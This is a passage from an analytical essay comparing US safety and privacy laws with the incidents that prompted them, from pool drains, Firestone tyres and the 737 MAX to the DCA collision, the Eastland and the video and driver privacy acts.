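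John Dingell, who helped write the House bill, blamed the Senate. The House had passed it 407 to 1, he recalled in the Congressional Record (2011), and then "our dear friends in the Senate got hold of the bill". He had a point about the exemptions. But much of the excess was already in the House committee's version, which covered every part of every product for children up to age 12 and allowed the same 180 days to comply.

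Congress narrowed the 2008 Act in August 2011 with *Public Law 112-28*, which applied the strictest lead limit only to goods made after that limit took effect. It exempted off-road vehicles and most second-hand goods from the lead limits and set looser ones for bicycles. It also required the CPSC to find cheaper tests for small makers, or to exempt them if there were none. Small makers were those with sales of no more than $1 million a year, and the relief covered products made in runs of up to 7,500. Another new exception gave the law a workable definition of a low-risk product, which the original Act had needed. It applied where a part needed lead to work, a child was unlikely to put it in the mouth, and using it would cause no measurable rise in blood lead.

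Congress took care to keep some protections in place. Small makers still have to send nursery products for outside testing, and the lead limits still apply to metal jewellery, which children swallow, even when it is sold second-hand. In *President signs H.R. 2715 to amend CPSIA* (2011), Kids In Danger noted with some relief that the sections named for Danny were intact.

### Pool drains

The Virginia Graeme Baker Pool and Spa Safety Act is an unusually narrow safety law. In June 2002, seven-year-old Graeme Baker sat on the drain of a hot tub, and the suction held her under water. The two men who freed her pulled so hard that the drain cover broke. Her mother, Nancy Baker, campaigned with Safe Kids Worldwide, and the family had influence because Graeme's grandfather was former Secretary of State James Baker. Even so, the law took more than five years to pass. Six months before it did, a pool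 drain fatally injured another girl, six-year-old Abigail Taylor, and Athletic Business' *New VGB Requirements Send Ripples Through the Aquatics Industry* credits news coverage of her case with much of the final push.

When a body covers a flat drain, it seals the drain, and the pump's suction holds it there with a force that a child, and often an adult, cannot overcome. A raised cover with openings on several sides is much harder to seal. Engineers had already written a standard for such covers, and the Act made it binding. From December 2008, manufacturers could sell only drain covers that met the standard, and public pools and spas had to install them. Public pools with a single drain that a body could block generally also needed another safeguard, such as a device that cuts the suction. For other drowning risks, Congress only offered grants to states that passed their own safety laws,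 as Pool & Spa News' *The Law of Safety* explains.

Between 1999 and 2008, the CPSC received 83 reports of entrapment, 11 of them fatal (CPSC). From 2012 to 2016, 16 incidents trapped 17 people and killed two, both in private spas (Claims Journal, 2017). The agency's own campaign, Pool Safely (2022), reports that yearly entrapment deaths have dropped by 76 percent since the Act passed. The numbers are very small, and the agency is evaluating a law it administers, but there is no obvious other explanation for a drop in this one kind of accident right after the covers changed.

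The two later deaths point to a gap in the Baker Act's coverage. The Act makes public pools replace old covers, but an old cover in a private hot tub can stay there until it breaks. A larger gap is that drains cause very few drownings. An average of 376 American children under 15 drowned in pools and spas each year from 2021 to 2023, more than 70 percent of them at homes, according to CPSC figures that ConsumerAffairs reported in June 2026. Fences and supervision affect that total far more than drain covers do. The Act did what its drafters designed it to do, but that was much narrower than preventing child drowning in general.

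### Firestone tyres and the ignition switch that nobody saw

In August 2000 Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres, most of them fitted to Ford Explorers. The tread peeled off at speed, especially in hot weather, and the vehicles often rolled over. Regulators linked 271 American deaths to the tyres. Before the recall, Ford had replaced the tyres on vehicles in Saudi Arabia and several other countries, but American law did not require it to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Both companies also had injury claims and warranty records that showed a pattern, but the agency had never asked to see them.

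Congress responded in about two months with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. The act required companies to report foreign safety recalls to NHTSA within five working days and to send it regular "early warning" data on deaths, injuries, warranty claims, complaints and field reports. The first of these early warning reports arrived in 2003. Both duties easily pass the counterfactual test, because the foreign recalls and the claims would have given NHTSA good reason to investigate Firestone at least a year sooner.

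For the next decade, the system failed to expose a defect in more than two million General Motors cars. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine, cut the power steering and switched off the airbags. GM recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

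Early warning data consist mostly of counts, sorted by vehicle model and by about two dozen broad component categories. Tyre failures show up clearly in such a table because tyres have their own category, but ignition switches did not. GM's defective switches stalled engines, which GM staff treated as an inconvenience, and kept airbags from opening, which looked like an airbag problem. Manufacturers chose the category for each incident, and NHTSA rarely checked their choices, as the Transportation Department's inspector general complained in 2015.

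In 2007 an NHTSA official noticed the airbag problem and proposed an investigation, but a panel rejected the proposal because the Cobalt's record did not stand out from those of similar cars. Part of the problem was that officials did not understand that turning the key disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper had worked this out from a single crash that year, and NHTSA had his report.

GM's conduct was worse. Its engineers had known about the stalling for years, and one of them approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, which misled the company's later investigators. GM paid a $35 million penalty for failing to report the defect on time, a duty that long predated the TREAD Act.

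The Act addressed the Firestone failure, in which companies could see a pattern that the regulator could not. It was poorly suited to a rare defect that causes one fault, which then causes another. More reports of the same kind would not have helped much, because finding such a defect required someone who knew how the car worked to read individual crash files.

### Ten years to a rear camera

Cameron Gulbransen was two years old when his father, a paediatrician, backed over him in the family's driveway on Long Island in October 2002. The driver of a sport utility vehicle cannot see a toddler close behind the bumper in any mirror. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act became law in February 2008. It required NHTSA to widen the rear view that drivers must have, by mirrors, sensors, cameras or anything else that worked, and to issue a final rule within three years. But it let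 the Secretary of Transportation set a new deadline by writing to Congress.

In December 2010, NHTSA proposed a rule that would in effect have required cameras. Successive secretaries then postponed the final rule several times, and a draft spent about a year and a half at the White House office that reviews the costs and benefits of regulations. Cass Sunstein, co-author of the paper on availability cascades, ran that office when the draft arrived.

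The dispute was over cost. NHTSA estimated that a backup camera would add about $140 to the price of a car without a display screen and about $45 to one that already had a screen, or roughly $600 million a year in total. Backing vehicles killed about 210 people a year, and the agency expected cameras to prevent between 58 and 69 of those deaths once every car had one, which would take decades. Even with prevented injuries included, the costs exceeded the benefits that officials could express in dollars. The case for the rule rested partly on harms they could not price, since many of the victims were small children and the driver was often a parent.

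Gulbransen's father and several safety groups sued in 2013. NHTSA issued the rule on 31 March 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case. Every new car had to comply from May 2018, though many buyers were already getting cameras by then.

The camera only partly passes the counterfactual test. Cameron's father would have seen him on the screen if he had looked at the right moment, and NHTSA expected cameras to prevent about three in ten such deaths.

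### Close matches and poor ones

| Law | Triggering incident | Enacted | Main duty in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREAD Act, early warning reports | Firestone recall, 2000 | November 2000 | 2003 |
| Baker Act, drain covers | Death in June 2002 | December 2007 | December 2008 |
| Gulbransen Act, rear visibility | Death in October 2002 | February 2008 | May 2018 |
| Keysar provision, registration cards | Death in May 1998 | August 2008 | June 2010 |
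| Lead limits in the same 2008 Act | Toy recalls, 2007 | August 2008 | February 2009 |

The three named laws here took between five and ten years to pass, although people often accuse such laws of being hasty. The two unnamed laws passed quickly. Congress passed all three named laws within eight months of one another, after the 2006 elections changed its majority, which suggests that Kingdon's politics stream influenced their timing more than any of the deaths did.

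The laws that do best on the counterfactual test are those whose drafters knew the physical cause of the accident and wrote a rule about it. The Baker Act is the clearest example. Lead testing also does well because the fault was untested paint, but the limit on lead in tyre stems had nothing to do with the toys that caused the alarm. The registration card does worse than its supporters hoped because it relies on parents to register the product, and most don't.

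The poor matches in coverage come from how each law defines its scope. The Baker Act targets a mechanism of injury, and the Keysar provision targets a list of products with a record of killing infants. The lead rules used the age of the child, a poor guide to whether a product will poison anyone, so handmade dolls and children's motorcycles fell under the same rule as mass-produced toy trains. TREAD covered every vehicle and nearly every part but missed the ignition switch defect, because its categories described individual parts and the defect was in how the parts interacted.

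Having a remedy ready before the incident mattered more than having a bill ready. The Baker Act could take effect in a year because engineers had already agreed on a drain cover. The Gulbransen Act set a goal but left the remedy to an agency, which then had to justify the cost, and the government could extend the deadline by letter. The lead rules were too rigid, with a fixed deadline and almost no power for regulators to make exceptions, and Congress spent the next three years making exceptions itself.

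## Aviation and shipping laws: pilot hours, the 737 MAX and lifeboats

Legislators responding to an air crash can usually learn what caused it, as with pool drain accidents, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil air accident in the United States and publishes a probable cause. The NTSB is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. The board's reports make it fairly easy to compare a law with the crash that prompted it.

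### Colgan Air and the 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The crew had slowed the plane for landing, and neither pilot noticed how fast its speed was falling. The control column then shook to warn that the wings could soon stall, or lose lift. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose and adding power, but the captain pulled back on the column. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) gives that response as the probable cause. It lists four contributing factors: the crew's failure to watch the airspeed, chatter during the descent, the captain's poor management of the flight, and Colgan's weak procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions.

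Congress responded with the *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010*. Its best-known provision requires every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate and sets the minimum experience for it at 1,500 flight hours. Previously, only captains needed the certificate, and new first officers needed about 250 hours. The captain of flight 3407 had flown 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, so both would have met the hours requirement, but the first officer did not hold the certificate.

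The rule is easier to defend than this comparison suggests, because Colgan hired the captain when he had only 618 hours. Under the 2010 Act he would have needed nearly 900 more before any airline could employ him. The first officer had 1,470 when she was hired, 30 short of the requirement. But a pilot can have many hours and still lack important experience. She had built up most of hers as a flight instructor in Arizona, and only six were in actual instrument conditions, where a pilot flies without outside visual cues. Minutes before the crash she told the captain that before joining Colgan she had "never seen icing conditions". The captain still had weaknesses after flying some 2,700 more hours at Colgan.

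Congress saw part of this problem, so the Act requires some of the hours to be flown in difficult conditions and lets the FAA give credit for coursework. In 2013 the FAA used that power to accept 750 hours from military pilots and 1,000 from graduates of approved aviation degree programs.

The 1,500-hour figure did not come from the investigators. The NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) lists the report's 46 conclusions. The first is that the crew was properly certificated and qualified, and none concerns a minimum number of hours. In October 2009, four months before the board finished its report, the House passed a bill requiring all airline pilots to hold a captain's certificate.

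Other parts of the Act matched the facts of the crash much better. The captain had failed three FAA flight tests before he applied to Colgan but disclosed only one. The Act created a database of pilots' records, including failed tests, which an airline must check before a new pilot starts work. Investigators also found that airline training had not prepared pilots for an unexpected stall or taught them to recover from a full one. The Act directed the FAA to require training in both, and extra training for pilots who performed badly.

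The fatigue provisions are an intermediate case. The board concluded that tiredness had probably impaired both pilots but could not say how much, and AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash* reports that members debated the point and left fatigue off the list of causes. The Act ordered new limits on duty hours based on sleep science. But the captain had been off duty for almost 22 hours before he reported for work, so no plausible limit would have stopped him from flying. The problem was where the pilots had rested. The captain had spent at least part of the night in the crew room at Newark, and the first officer had crossed the country overnight on two cargo planes from Seattle. The Act ordered a study of commuting and told the FAA to consider the results.

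| Requirement | What investigators found | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Airline transport certificate and 1,500 hours | Both pilots had the hours; the first officer lacked the certificate | August 2013 |
| New duty limits | Both were probably tired, but not from long shifts | January 2014 |
| Stall and remedial training | The captain pulled back at the stall warning | March 2019 |
| Pilot records database | The captain had not disclosed two failed tests | September 2024 |

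The provisions that best matched the causes of the crash took the longest to take effect. Congress wrote the certificate requirement to start after three years even if the FAA did nothing. The training and records provisions had no such default, and the FAA missed its deadlines. One section ordered the agency to finish a training rule it had proposed a month before the crash.

The whole package travelled on a bill to extend aviation taxes that were about to expire, which passed both chambers in two days.

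### The 737 MAX and the 2020 certification Act

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and in both, software had pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose, which made the control column feel lighter as the plane approached a stall, whereas federal rules require it to get heavier. Boeing solved this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The first version worked only at high speed and needed two kinds of sensor reading. Boeing then extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and left it dependent on a single sensor that measured the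 wing's angle to the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, and had left MCAS out of their manual.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to certify parts of the design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to them, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation was only part of what went wrong, as the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to be told did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful.

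The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020 as part of a year-end spending bill. By then Congress had a good deal of evidence, including Indonesia's final accident report, NTSB recommendations on how designers should predict pilots' reactions, and a long investigation by the House transportation committee. Ethiopia's final report came two years later.

To address the withheld information, the Act required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes to it. It also tightened delegation by requiring the FAA to review assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating certification of a critical system. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not pressure those employees. Pilots in both crashes had faced several confusing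 warnings at once, so the Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems met modern standards.

Of these provisions, the review of assumptions is the most likely to have helped had it been in force before the crashes. The disclosure duty works only if the company is honest, and deceiving the FAA was already a crime. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency. A review by FAA specialists would at least have required someone outside the company to ask what a crew would do if the sensor failed, though they might still have accepted Boeing's answer.

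The alerting rule was the least durable. Congress exempted two MAX models that were still awaiting certification when the deadline arrived, on the condition that Boeing add a further check on angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence false stall warnings across the whole MAX fleet. These changes addressed the original failure more directly than the rule they replaced.

The Act did less to address the months between the crashes. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Congress ordered an outside review of the method behind that estimate.

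### The door plug

Minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew out. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair rivets, and had put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. They had made no record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check.

The door plug failure came three years after the Act and involved the same manufacturer and the same family of aircraft. The clauses that best addressed MCAS concerned design, so they had no bearing on the door plug, which failed because of how Boeing had assembled it.

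Two broader clauses did apply to the factory. One created an expert panel on safety culture at companies with delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that many Boeing employees did not understand or trust the company's reporting channels. The other clause required manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and tracking what the company does about them. The FAA missed the deadline for that rule and issued it in April 2024, after the blowout. An earlier rule might not have helped much, because Boeing already had a voluntary system, which the NTSB later judged inadequate. The measures with an immediate effect on Boeing were grounding the planes and capping production, and the FAA took both using powers it had before the law passed.

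Congress had ordered the same kind of system for airlines after the Colgan crash, and its 2026 collision bill would require experts to examine the FAA's own system. Such systems are a general remedy, loosely relevant to almost any accident.

### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB listed the FAA's failures first in its probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route, and had not acted on earlier recommendations. Controllers also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

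Before the DCA mid-air collision, an airliner had aborted its landing because a helicopter was within 200 feet. A working group at the airport then recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, known as Route 4. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told AVweb that the agency had also been warning about the limits of "see and avoid" for more than fifty years. AVweb quotes her as calling the crash "100% preventable".

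The board had also repeatedly recommended ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the aircraft around them, but the FAA had never required it. Aircraft near busy airports must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The helicopter's crew was flying with its transmitter off, and ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) adds that the transmitter did not work. But a receiver in the helicopter could still have shown its crew the jet. Homendy has said that the two aircraft would not have collided if both had carried ADS-B In.

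Congress then had two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act, from Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, required ADS-B In and limited when military aircraft could fly without broadcasting their position. It passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025, but the Pentagon withdrew its support shortly before the House voted on 24 February 2026. The House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds its fast-track procedure required, according to the Washington Examiner's *House fails to pass ROTOR Act after Pentagon raises late objections* (2026). OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill would expose military aircraft, and that Sam Graves of the transportation committee called it an "unworkable government mandate".

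Rogers and Graves preferred their own ALERT Act. Two days after the vote, all the NTSB's members signed a letter objecting that the act would not carry out many of the board's recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In (NTSB (2026)). Graves had to delay a vote he had planned for the following week (Bloomberg Government, *House Delays Aviation Safety Measure as Stand-off Continues* (2026)). An amended version passed by 396 to 10 on 14 April. It tried to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations, more than the Senate's bill did.

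Negotiators settled the civilian rules in November and the military ones on 7 December 2026. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, sets out the terms:

- Aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out must also have ADS-B In working by the end of 2031.
- Military aircraft may no longer go without broadcasting on routine, proficiency or official transport flights, though special missions keep an exception.
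- The FAA must review published helicopter routes nationwide and report to Congress on whether they are safe.

Neither chamber had voted on the final text when the deal was announced. Committee leaders expected to add it to a year-end package, quite possibly a government funding bill.

The compromise does well on the counterfactual test because it covers the missing receiver, the silent transmitter and the neglected route. It also applies widely, to private and business aircraft as well as airlines. But a remedy that investigators had recommended before the crash will not become compulsory until almost seven years after it.

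### Lifeboats, from the Titanic to the Eastland

All these laws at least pushed in a safe direction. An older shipping law is the standard example of a safety law that may have done harm.

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with about 2,200 people aboard and lifeboat places for 1,178. About 1,500 died. British rules based the number of boats on a ship's tonnage, and nobody had updated them for liners of that size. More boats would have saved more people, though perhaps not everyone, because the crew was still struggling to launch the last two when the sea reached the deck.

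The United States enacted the lifeboat requirement in the Seamen's Act of March 1915, though most of the Act had nothing to do with the *Titanic*. Andrew Furuseth, the leader of the sailors' union, had campaigned for two decades to improve seamen's working conditions and stop them from being imprisoned for leaving their ships. The disaster helped his bill, and Congress added the lifeboat clauses to it, much as it added the new-drug section to the pending bill in 1938.

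During the debate, a steamship manager warned that some of the shallow passenger boats on the Great Lakes would "turn turtle" if they carried so much extra weight on their upper decks. On 24 July 1915 the *Eastland*, still tied to a wharf in Chicago with about 2,500 people aboard for a company picnic, rolled onto its side in the river. More than 840 people died. Three weeks earlier, the owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing around 15 tons.

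The historian George Hilton, whose 1995 book on the *Eastland* is the fullest account, blamed the capsizing on the additional lifeboats. The ship capsized the first time it was fully loaded after they were added. Nobody disputes that the boats made it less stable. Weight high on a ship raises its centre of gravity, which weakens the force that brings it upright after it leans.

It is much harder to say whether the *Eastland* would have capsized without the new boats and rafts. It had leaned alarmingly with a large crowd in 1904, when it carried fewer boats. Shortly before it capsized, its owners laid many tons of concrete on its decks. Its balance depended on water tanks that the engineer filled and emptied by judgement, and in 1935 a federal appeals court blamed his handling of them. The passengers, at 140 pounds each, would have weighed about 175 tons, more than ten times as much as the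 new boats and rafts.

The link to the law is even weaker, because the lifeboat rules did not take effect until November 1915. The owners added boats early, which let them license the ship for several hundred more passengers. The evidence supports saying that the boats made a dangerous ship worse and that the coming law gave its owners a reason to add them, but not that the *Titanic*'s law sank the *Eastland*. The rule's clearest fault is that it required more weight on deck without requiring anyone to test whether the ship could carry it.

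MCAS is a better-documented example of the same problem. Boeing added it to meet a safety rule about how the controls should feel near a stall, and it clearly helped cause both crashes.

### What an independent investigator adds

The Department of Commerce ran the first federal inquiry into the *Eastland*, although its own Steamboat Inspection Service had licensed the ship. Critics in Chicago called the inquiry a whitewash. Congress eventually removed that conflict of interest in transport by creating the NTSB in 1967 and making it fully independent in 1974. The NTSB cannot issue rules or fines, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in suits for damages. It could therefore name the FAA as a cause of the Washington collision, which would have been awkward for the FAA to do itself.

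The board also addresses recommendations from each investigation to a particular agency and keeps them on file even if the agency rejects them. In Kingdon's terms, this gives the proposal stream a steady supply of remedies based on past accidents. Proposals for an AI accident investigator are meant to create a similar supply for AI.

The main weakness of the board's recommendations is that the FAA can refuse them. After Colgan, the board's chairman complained that the FAA often failed to act on its advice. In response, the 2010 Act required the Transportation Department to report to Congress every year on airline recommendations that it had rejected or not yet carried out. The reports did not lead to an ADS-B In requirement. Some refusals may be reasonable, because the board, unlike a regulator, does not have to balance costs against benefits.

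Congress has often acted before the investigators finished. The House voted for the new pilot certificate rule while the Colgan investigation was still open, and the Senate passed the ROTOR Act about a month before the board published its conclusions on the collision. The collision report supported the ROTOR Act's central requirement, which came from recommendations the board had made years before. The Colgan report did not support the hours rule, because its number came from an existing licence. Because the Senate acted early, its bill left out many of the board's 50 recommendations on the collision, and negotiators spent much of 2026 adding more of them.

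## Data laws: video rentals, driver records and breach notices

The United States has no counterpart to the NTSB for personal records, so no independent body publishes a probable cause when someone leaks or misuses them. Congress wrote two of its best-known laws on such records after news reports about a judge's video rentals and an actress's murder.

### Judge Bork's videos

In September 1987 the Senate Judiciary Committee was holding hearings on Robert Bork, an appeals court judge whom President Reagan had nominated to the Supreme Court. Privacy was already a main subject because Bork took a narrow view of the constitutional right to it. A video shop clerk then gave a reporter from *Washington City Paper*, a local weekly, a list of 146 films the Bork family had rented, and the paper ran a profile of the judge based on the titles. The films were unremarkable, and Bork later joked that it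 was embarrassing for the world to learn he watched dull movies.

Senators on both sides of the nomination were furious. Alan Simpson of Wyoming told his colleagues that the story seemed "more real than anything I know about the right to privacy", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill that followed, *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988). His remark is an excellent example of the availability heuristic that Kuran and Sunstein discuss. Patrick Leahy of Vermont warned that computers would make it easy to combine what a person bought, ate and watched, and whom they telephoned, into a single profile.

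Representative Al McCandless of California introduced the first bill on 21 October 1987, less than a month after the article. Bork's list therefore led Congress to write a bill as well as pass it, whereas thalidomide helped to pass a bill that Kefauver had already written. The Senate passed the bill in October 1988, and the House followed by voice vote a week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Video Privacy Protection Bill*.

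The Video Privacy Protection Act makes a "video tape service provider" liable if it knowingly discloses information that identifies a customer as having requested or obtained specific videos. The provider may disclose it with the customer's written consent, to police with a warrant, subpoena or court order, and for a few routine purposes such as collecting debts. It must also destroy old records, generally within a year after it stops needing them. A customer can sue for at least $2,500, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

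Direct marketers, who traded customer lists, disliked the bill. At the hearing printed in the House and Senate Judiciary Committees' *Video and Library Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1989), Representative Carlos Moorhead of California said that covering mail-order sellers went "far beyond fixing the Bork problem". The marketers won a concession in committee. As introduced in the Senate, the bill let shops pass on names and addresses only if the list revealed nothing about the subject of the films. Unless the customer opted out, the committee's version let a shop tell marketers what kind of film the customer liked, but not the titles.

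The Act does well on the counterfactual test, with one gap. Its duty falls on the shop, and a customer might have no claim against the shop if a clerk leaked a list in defiance of an explicit store policy against disclosure. The committee wrote that employers are generally responsible for what staff do as part of their jobs, but that such a policy might be relevant.

### Why film titles and not medical records

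From 1988, federal law protected the privacy of video rental records, but no general federal law protected medical records until national privacy rules took effect in 2003.

Congress knew about the gap. In 1977 a federal privacy commission had recommended that any organisation keeping confidential records about people should have a legal duty not to disclose them without consent, with limited exceptions such as a search warrant. The commission had in mind insurance, bank, telephone, employment, school, tax and medical records. But both before and after its report, Congress legislated for one kind of record at a time, covering credit reports in 1970, school records in 1974 and cable television viewing in 1984. Bork would therefore have had more legal protection if he had watched the same films on cable.

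The omission of libraries is more revealing, because there was better evidence of abuse there. The sponsors had included library records in the bill. Judith Krug of the American Library Association told the hearing that a sheriff's office in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had demanded the names of everyone who had borrowed books on the occult in the past year. In Albany, New York, a student found an abandoned baby and took it to the authorities, and police then asked her college librarian whether she had borrowed books on infant care. Thirty-eight states already protected library records, but unevenly. The Senate committee dropped the library section because it could not settle how the section should apply to law enforcement.

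The choice of which records to protect seems to have depended more on politics than on how sensitive the records were. The video shops supported the bill, the marketers kept most of their lists, and every member of Congress could imagine a reporter asking for their own rental records. A law on library records had to satisfy the police, and one on medical records would have had to satisfy hospitals, insurers and employers, who had far more at stake than video shops.

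### From the video shop to the tracking pixel

The Act covers sellers of "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The committee gave laser discs and reels of film as examples of similar materials, but courts later read the phrase to include streaming. Raysman (2013), in *Video Privacy Law and Online Services*, explained that the Act mattered again because online video services had links to social networks where people shared what they watched. The Act required fresh written consent for each disclosure, which Netflix found too awkward for such sharing, and Congress amended it so that customers could consent online for up to two years at a time.

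Plaintiffs then began suing over tracking pixels, small pieces of code that website owners install on their pages. When a Facebook user opens a page with Facebook's pixel, the user's browser can send Facebook the page's address and a number that identifies the user's account. If the page contains a video, Facebook may learn that a particular person watched it. Plaintiffs have brought class actions and mass arbitrations on this theory over about five years, according to the law firm ZwillGen's article *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA "Consumers"* (2026). The parties argue over which businesses count as video providers, whether data from cookies identify a person, and who counts as a "consumer". Congress set the $2,500 minimum with a single shop's customer in mind, but a class of a million viewers could ask for $2.5 billion.

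The dispute over who counts as a "consumer" has reached the Supreme Court. In 2022 Michael Salazar signed up for the newsletter of 247Sports, a college sports site that Paramount owned, and watched videos there. The site's videos carried Facebook's pixel, according to *The Supreme Court's Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026), an article from the liberal legal commentary site Balls & Strikes. The Act protects any "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider". Two appeals courts have held that subscribing to anything the provider offers is enough. The Sixth Circuit, which ruled against Salazar, and the D.C. Circuit require a subscription to audiovisual material, according to Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take On Definition of Consumer Under VPPA*.

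The 1988 committee report partly supports Salazar. Its drafters realised that a department store might sell videotapes with other goods, and they wanted the law to cover only the video purchases. They put that limit in the definition of the protected information and left the definition of "consumer" broad. On that reading, it does not matter that Salazar subscribed to a newsletter, because the information Facebook received was about videos. Paramount's better argument is about the law's purpose, since a free clip beside a sports article has little in common with a rented cassette.

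The justices heard the case on 14 October 2026. *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan found the language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply ask for consent. Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many lower-court judges had rejected the literal reading. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several justices as hesitant, while *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory* (Ford, 2026) expected the privacy side to win. The Court had not ruled by early December.

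Even if Salazar wins, the Act's protection will have an odd limit. When a reader opens an article about depression that includes a short video, the Act may stop the publisher from telling Facebook about the video, but it does not stop the publisher from telling Facebook about an article that has no video.

### Rebecca Schaeffer's address

In July 1989 Robert Bardo, an obsessed fan, shot the 21-year-old television actress Rebecca Schaeffer at the door of her Los Angeles apartment building. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Records Led Suspect to Actress-Victim* reported that six weeks before the shooting he had taken a signed publicity photograph to a detective agency in Tucson, Arizona, and said she was an old friend he wanted to send a gift to. For $250 the agency asked a contact in California, whom it refused to name, to search public records. The contact apparently found her address on her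 driving licence record.

Anyone could request a driver's information by visiting a California Department of Motor Vehicles office, paying as little as $1, and filling in a form with their name and reason for asking. The department had received more than 16 million requests for driver and vehicle information in the previous year. Its staff were supposed to refuse anyone who seemed likely to harass the driver, but officials conceded that people could lie on the form.

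California soon restricted access to its records, but the House bill, the *Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1993*, sponsored by Jim Moran of Virginia, came more than four years after the murder. Senator Barbara Boxer of California introduced a similar bill. She cited Schaeffer, and also anti-abortion activists who had used motor-vehicle records to find people's homes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. "Can we afford to wait until every state has their own tragedy?" she asked the Senate, according to the journalism magazine AJR, which added that the bill's supporters had anecdotes but no statistics on how often such records led to violence.

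The Senate put Boxer's bill into a large crime bill in November 1993 without a public hearing. RCFP's *Journalist, SPJ official testify against bill that would close access* (1994) covers the House hearing that followed, where journalists said that stalkers could learn addresses elsewhere and that the press needed the records. Reporters had used them to show that many Minnesota pilots had alcohol-related driving offences, which led to changes in federal pilot licence rules. The final Act partly met the journalists' objection by leaving accidents, driving violations and licence status unprotected. It became law in September 1994 and gave the states three years to comply.

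### What the investigator exemption allows

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act bars state motor-vehicle departments from knowingly disclosing personal information such as a name and address, except for fourteen permitted uses. One covers licensed private investigators, and critics noticed at once that Bardo had used a detective agency. AJR called it ironic that such agencies would keep their access.

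The wording is narrower than that criticism implies. *Prohibition on Release and Use of Certain Personal Information* (2023), the text in the United States Code, lets a licensed agency use the records "for any purpose permitted under this subsection". An investigator therefore needs a client whose reason is already on the list, such as an insurer investigating a claim or a party to a lawsuit. Sending a gift to an old friend is not on the list, so if the Act had been in force in 1989, the Tucson agency would have broken it even if it believed Bardo's story.

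But the Act gives the department little means of knowing why an investigator wants a record. It does not require the investigator to prove the purpose or name the client, or require anyone to ask the driver. Someone in Bardo's position could have falsely claimed that he meant to sue Schaeffer, because one permitted use is "investigation in anticipation of litigation". An agency that believed him would have thought the purpose was lawful. Records can also still pass through a chain of middlemen, since a recipient may resell the information for another permitted use.

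The Act does make the channel riskier for everyone involved. Making a false statement to obtain a record is an offence, though the Act's only criminal penalty is a fine. The victim can sue for at least $2,500, and resellers must keep a record for five years of who received the information and why. Those records would have identified the unnamed California contact, but only after the murder.

The 1994 law originally let a state release an individual driver's record to anyone who asked, for any reason, if it had told drivers about the practice and given them a chance to opt out. A driver who overlooked the notice was not protected from someone like Bardo. In 1999, Congress changed the law to require the driver's express consent.

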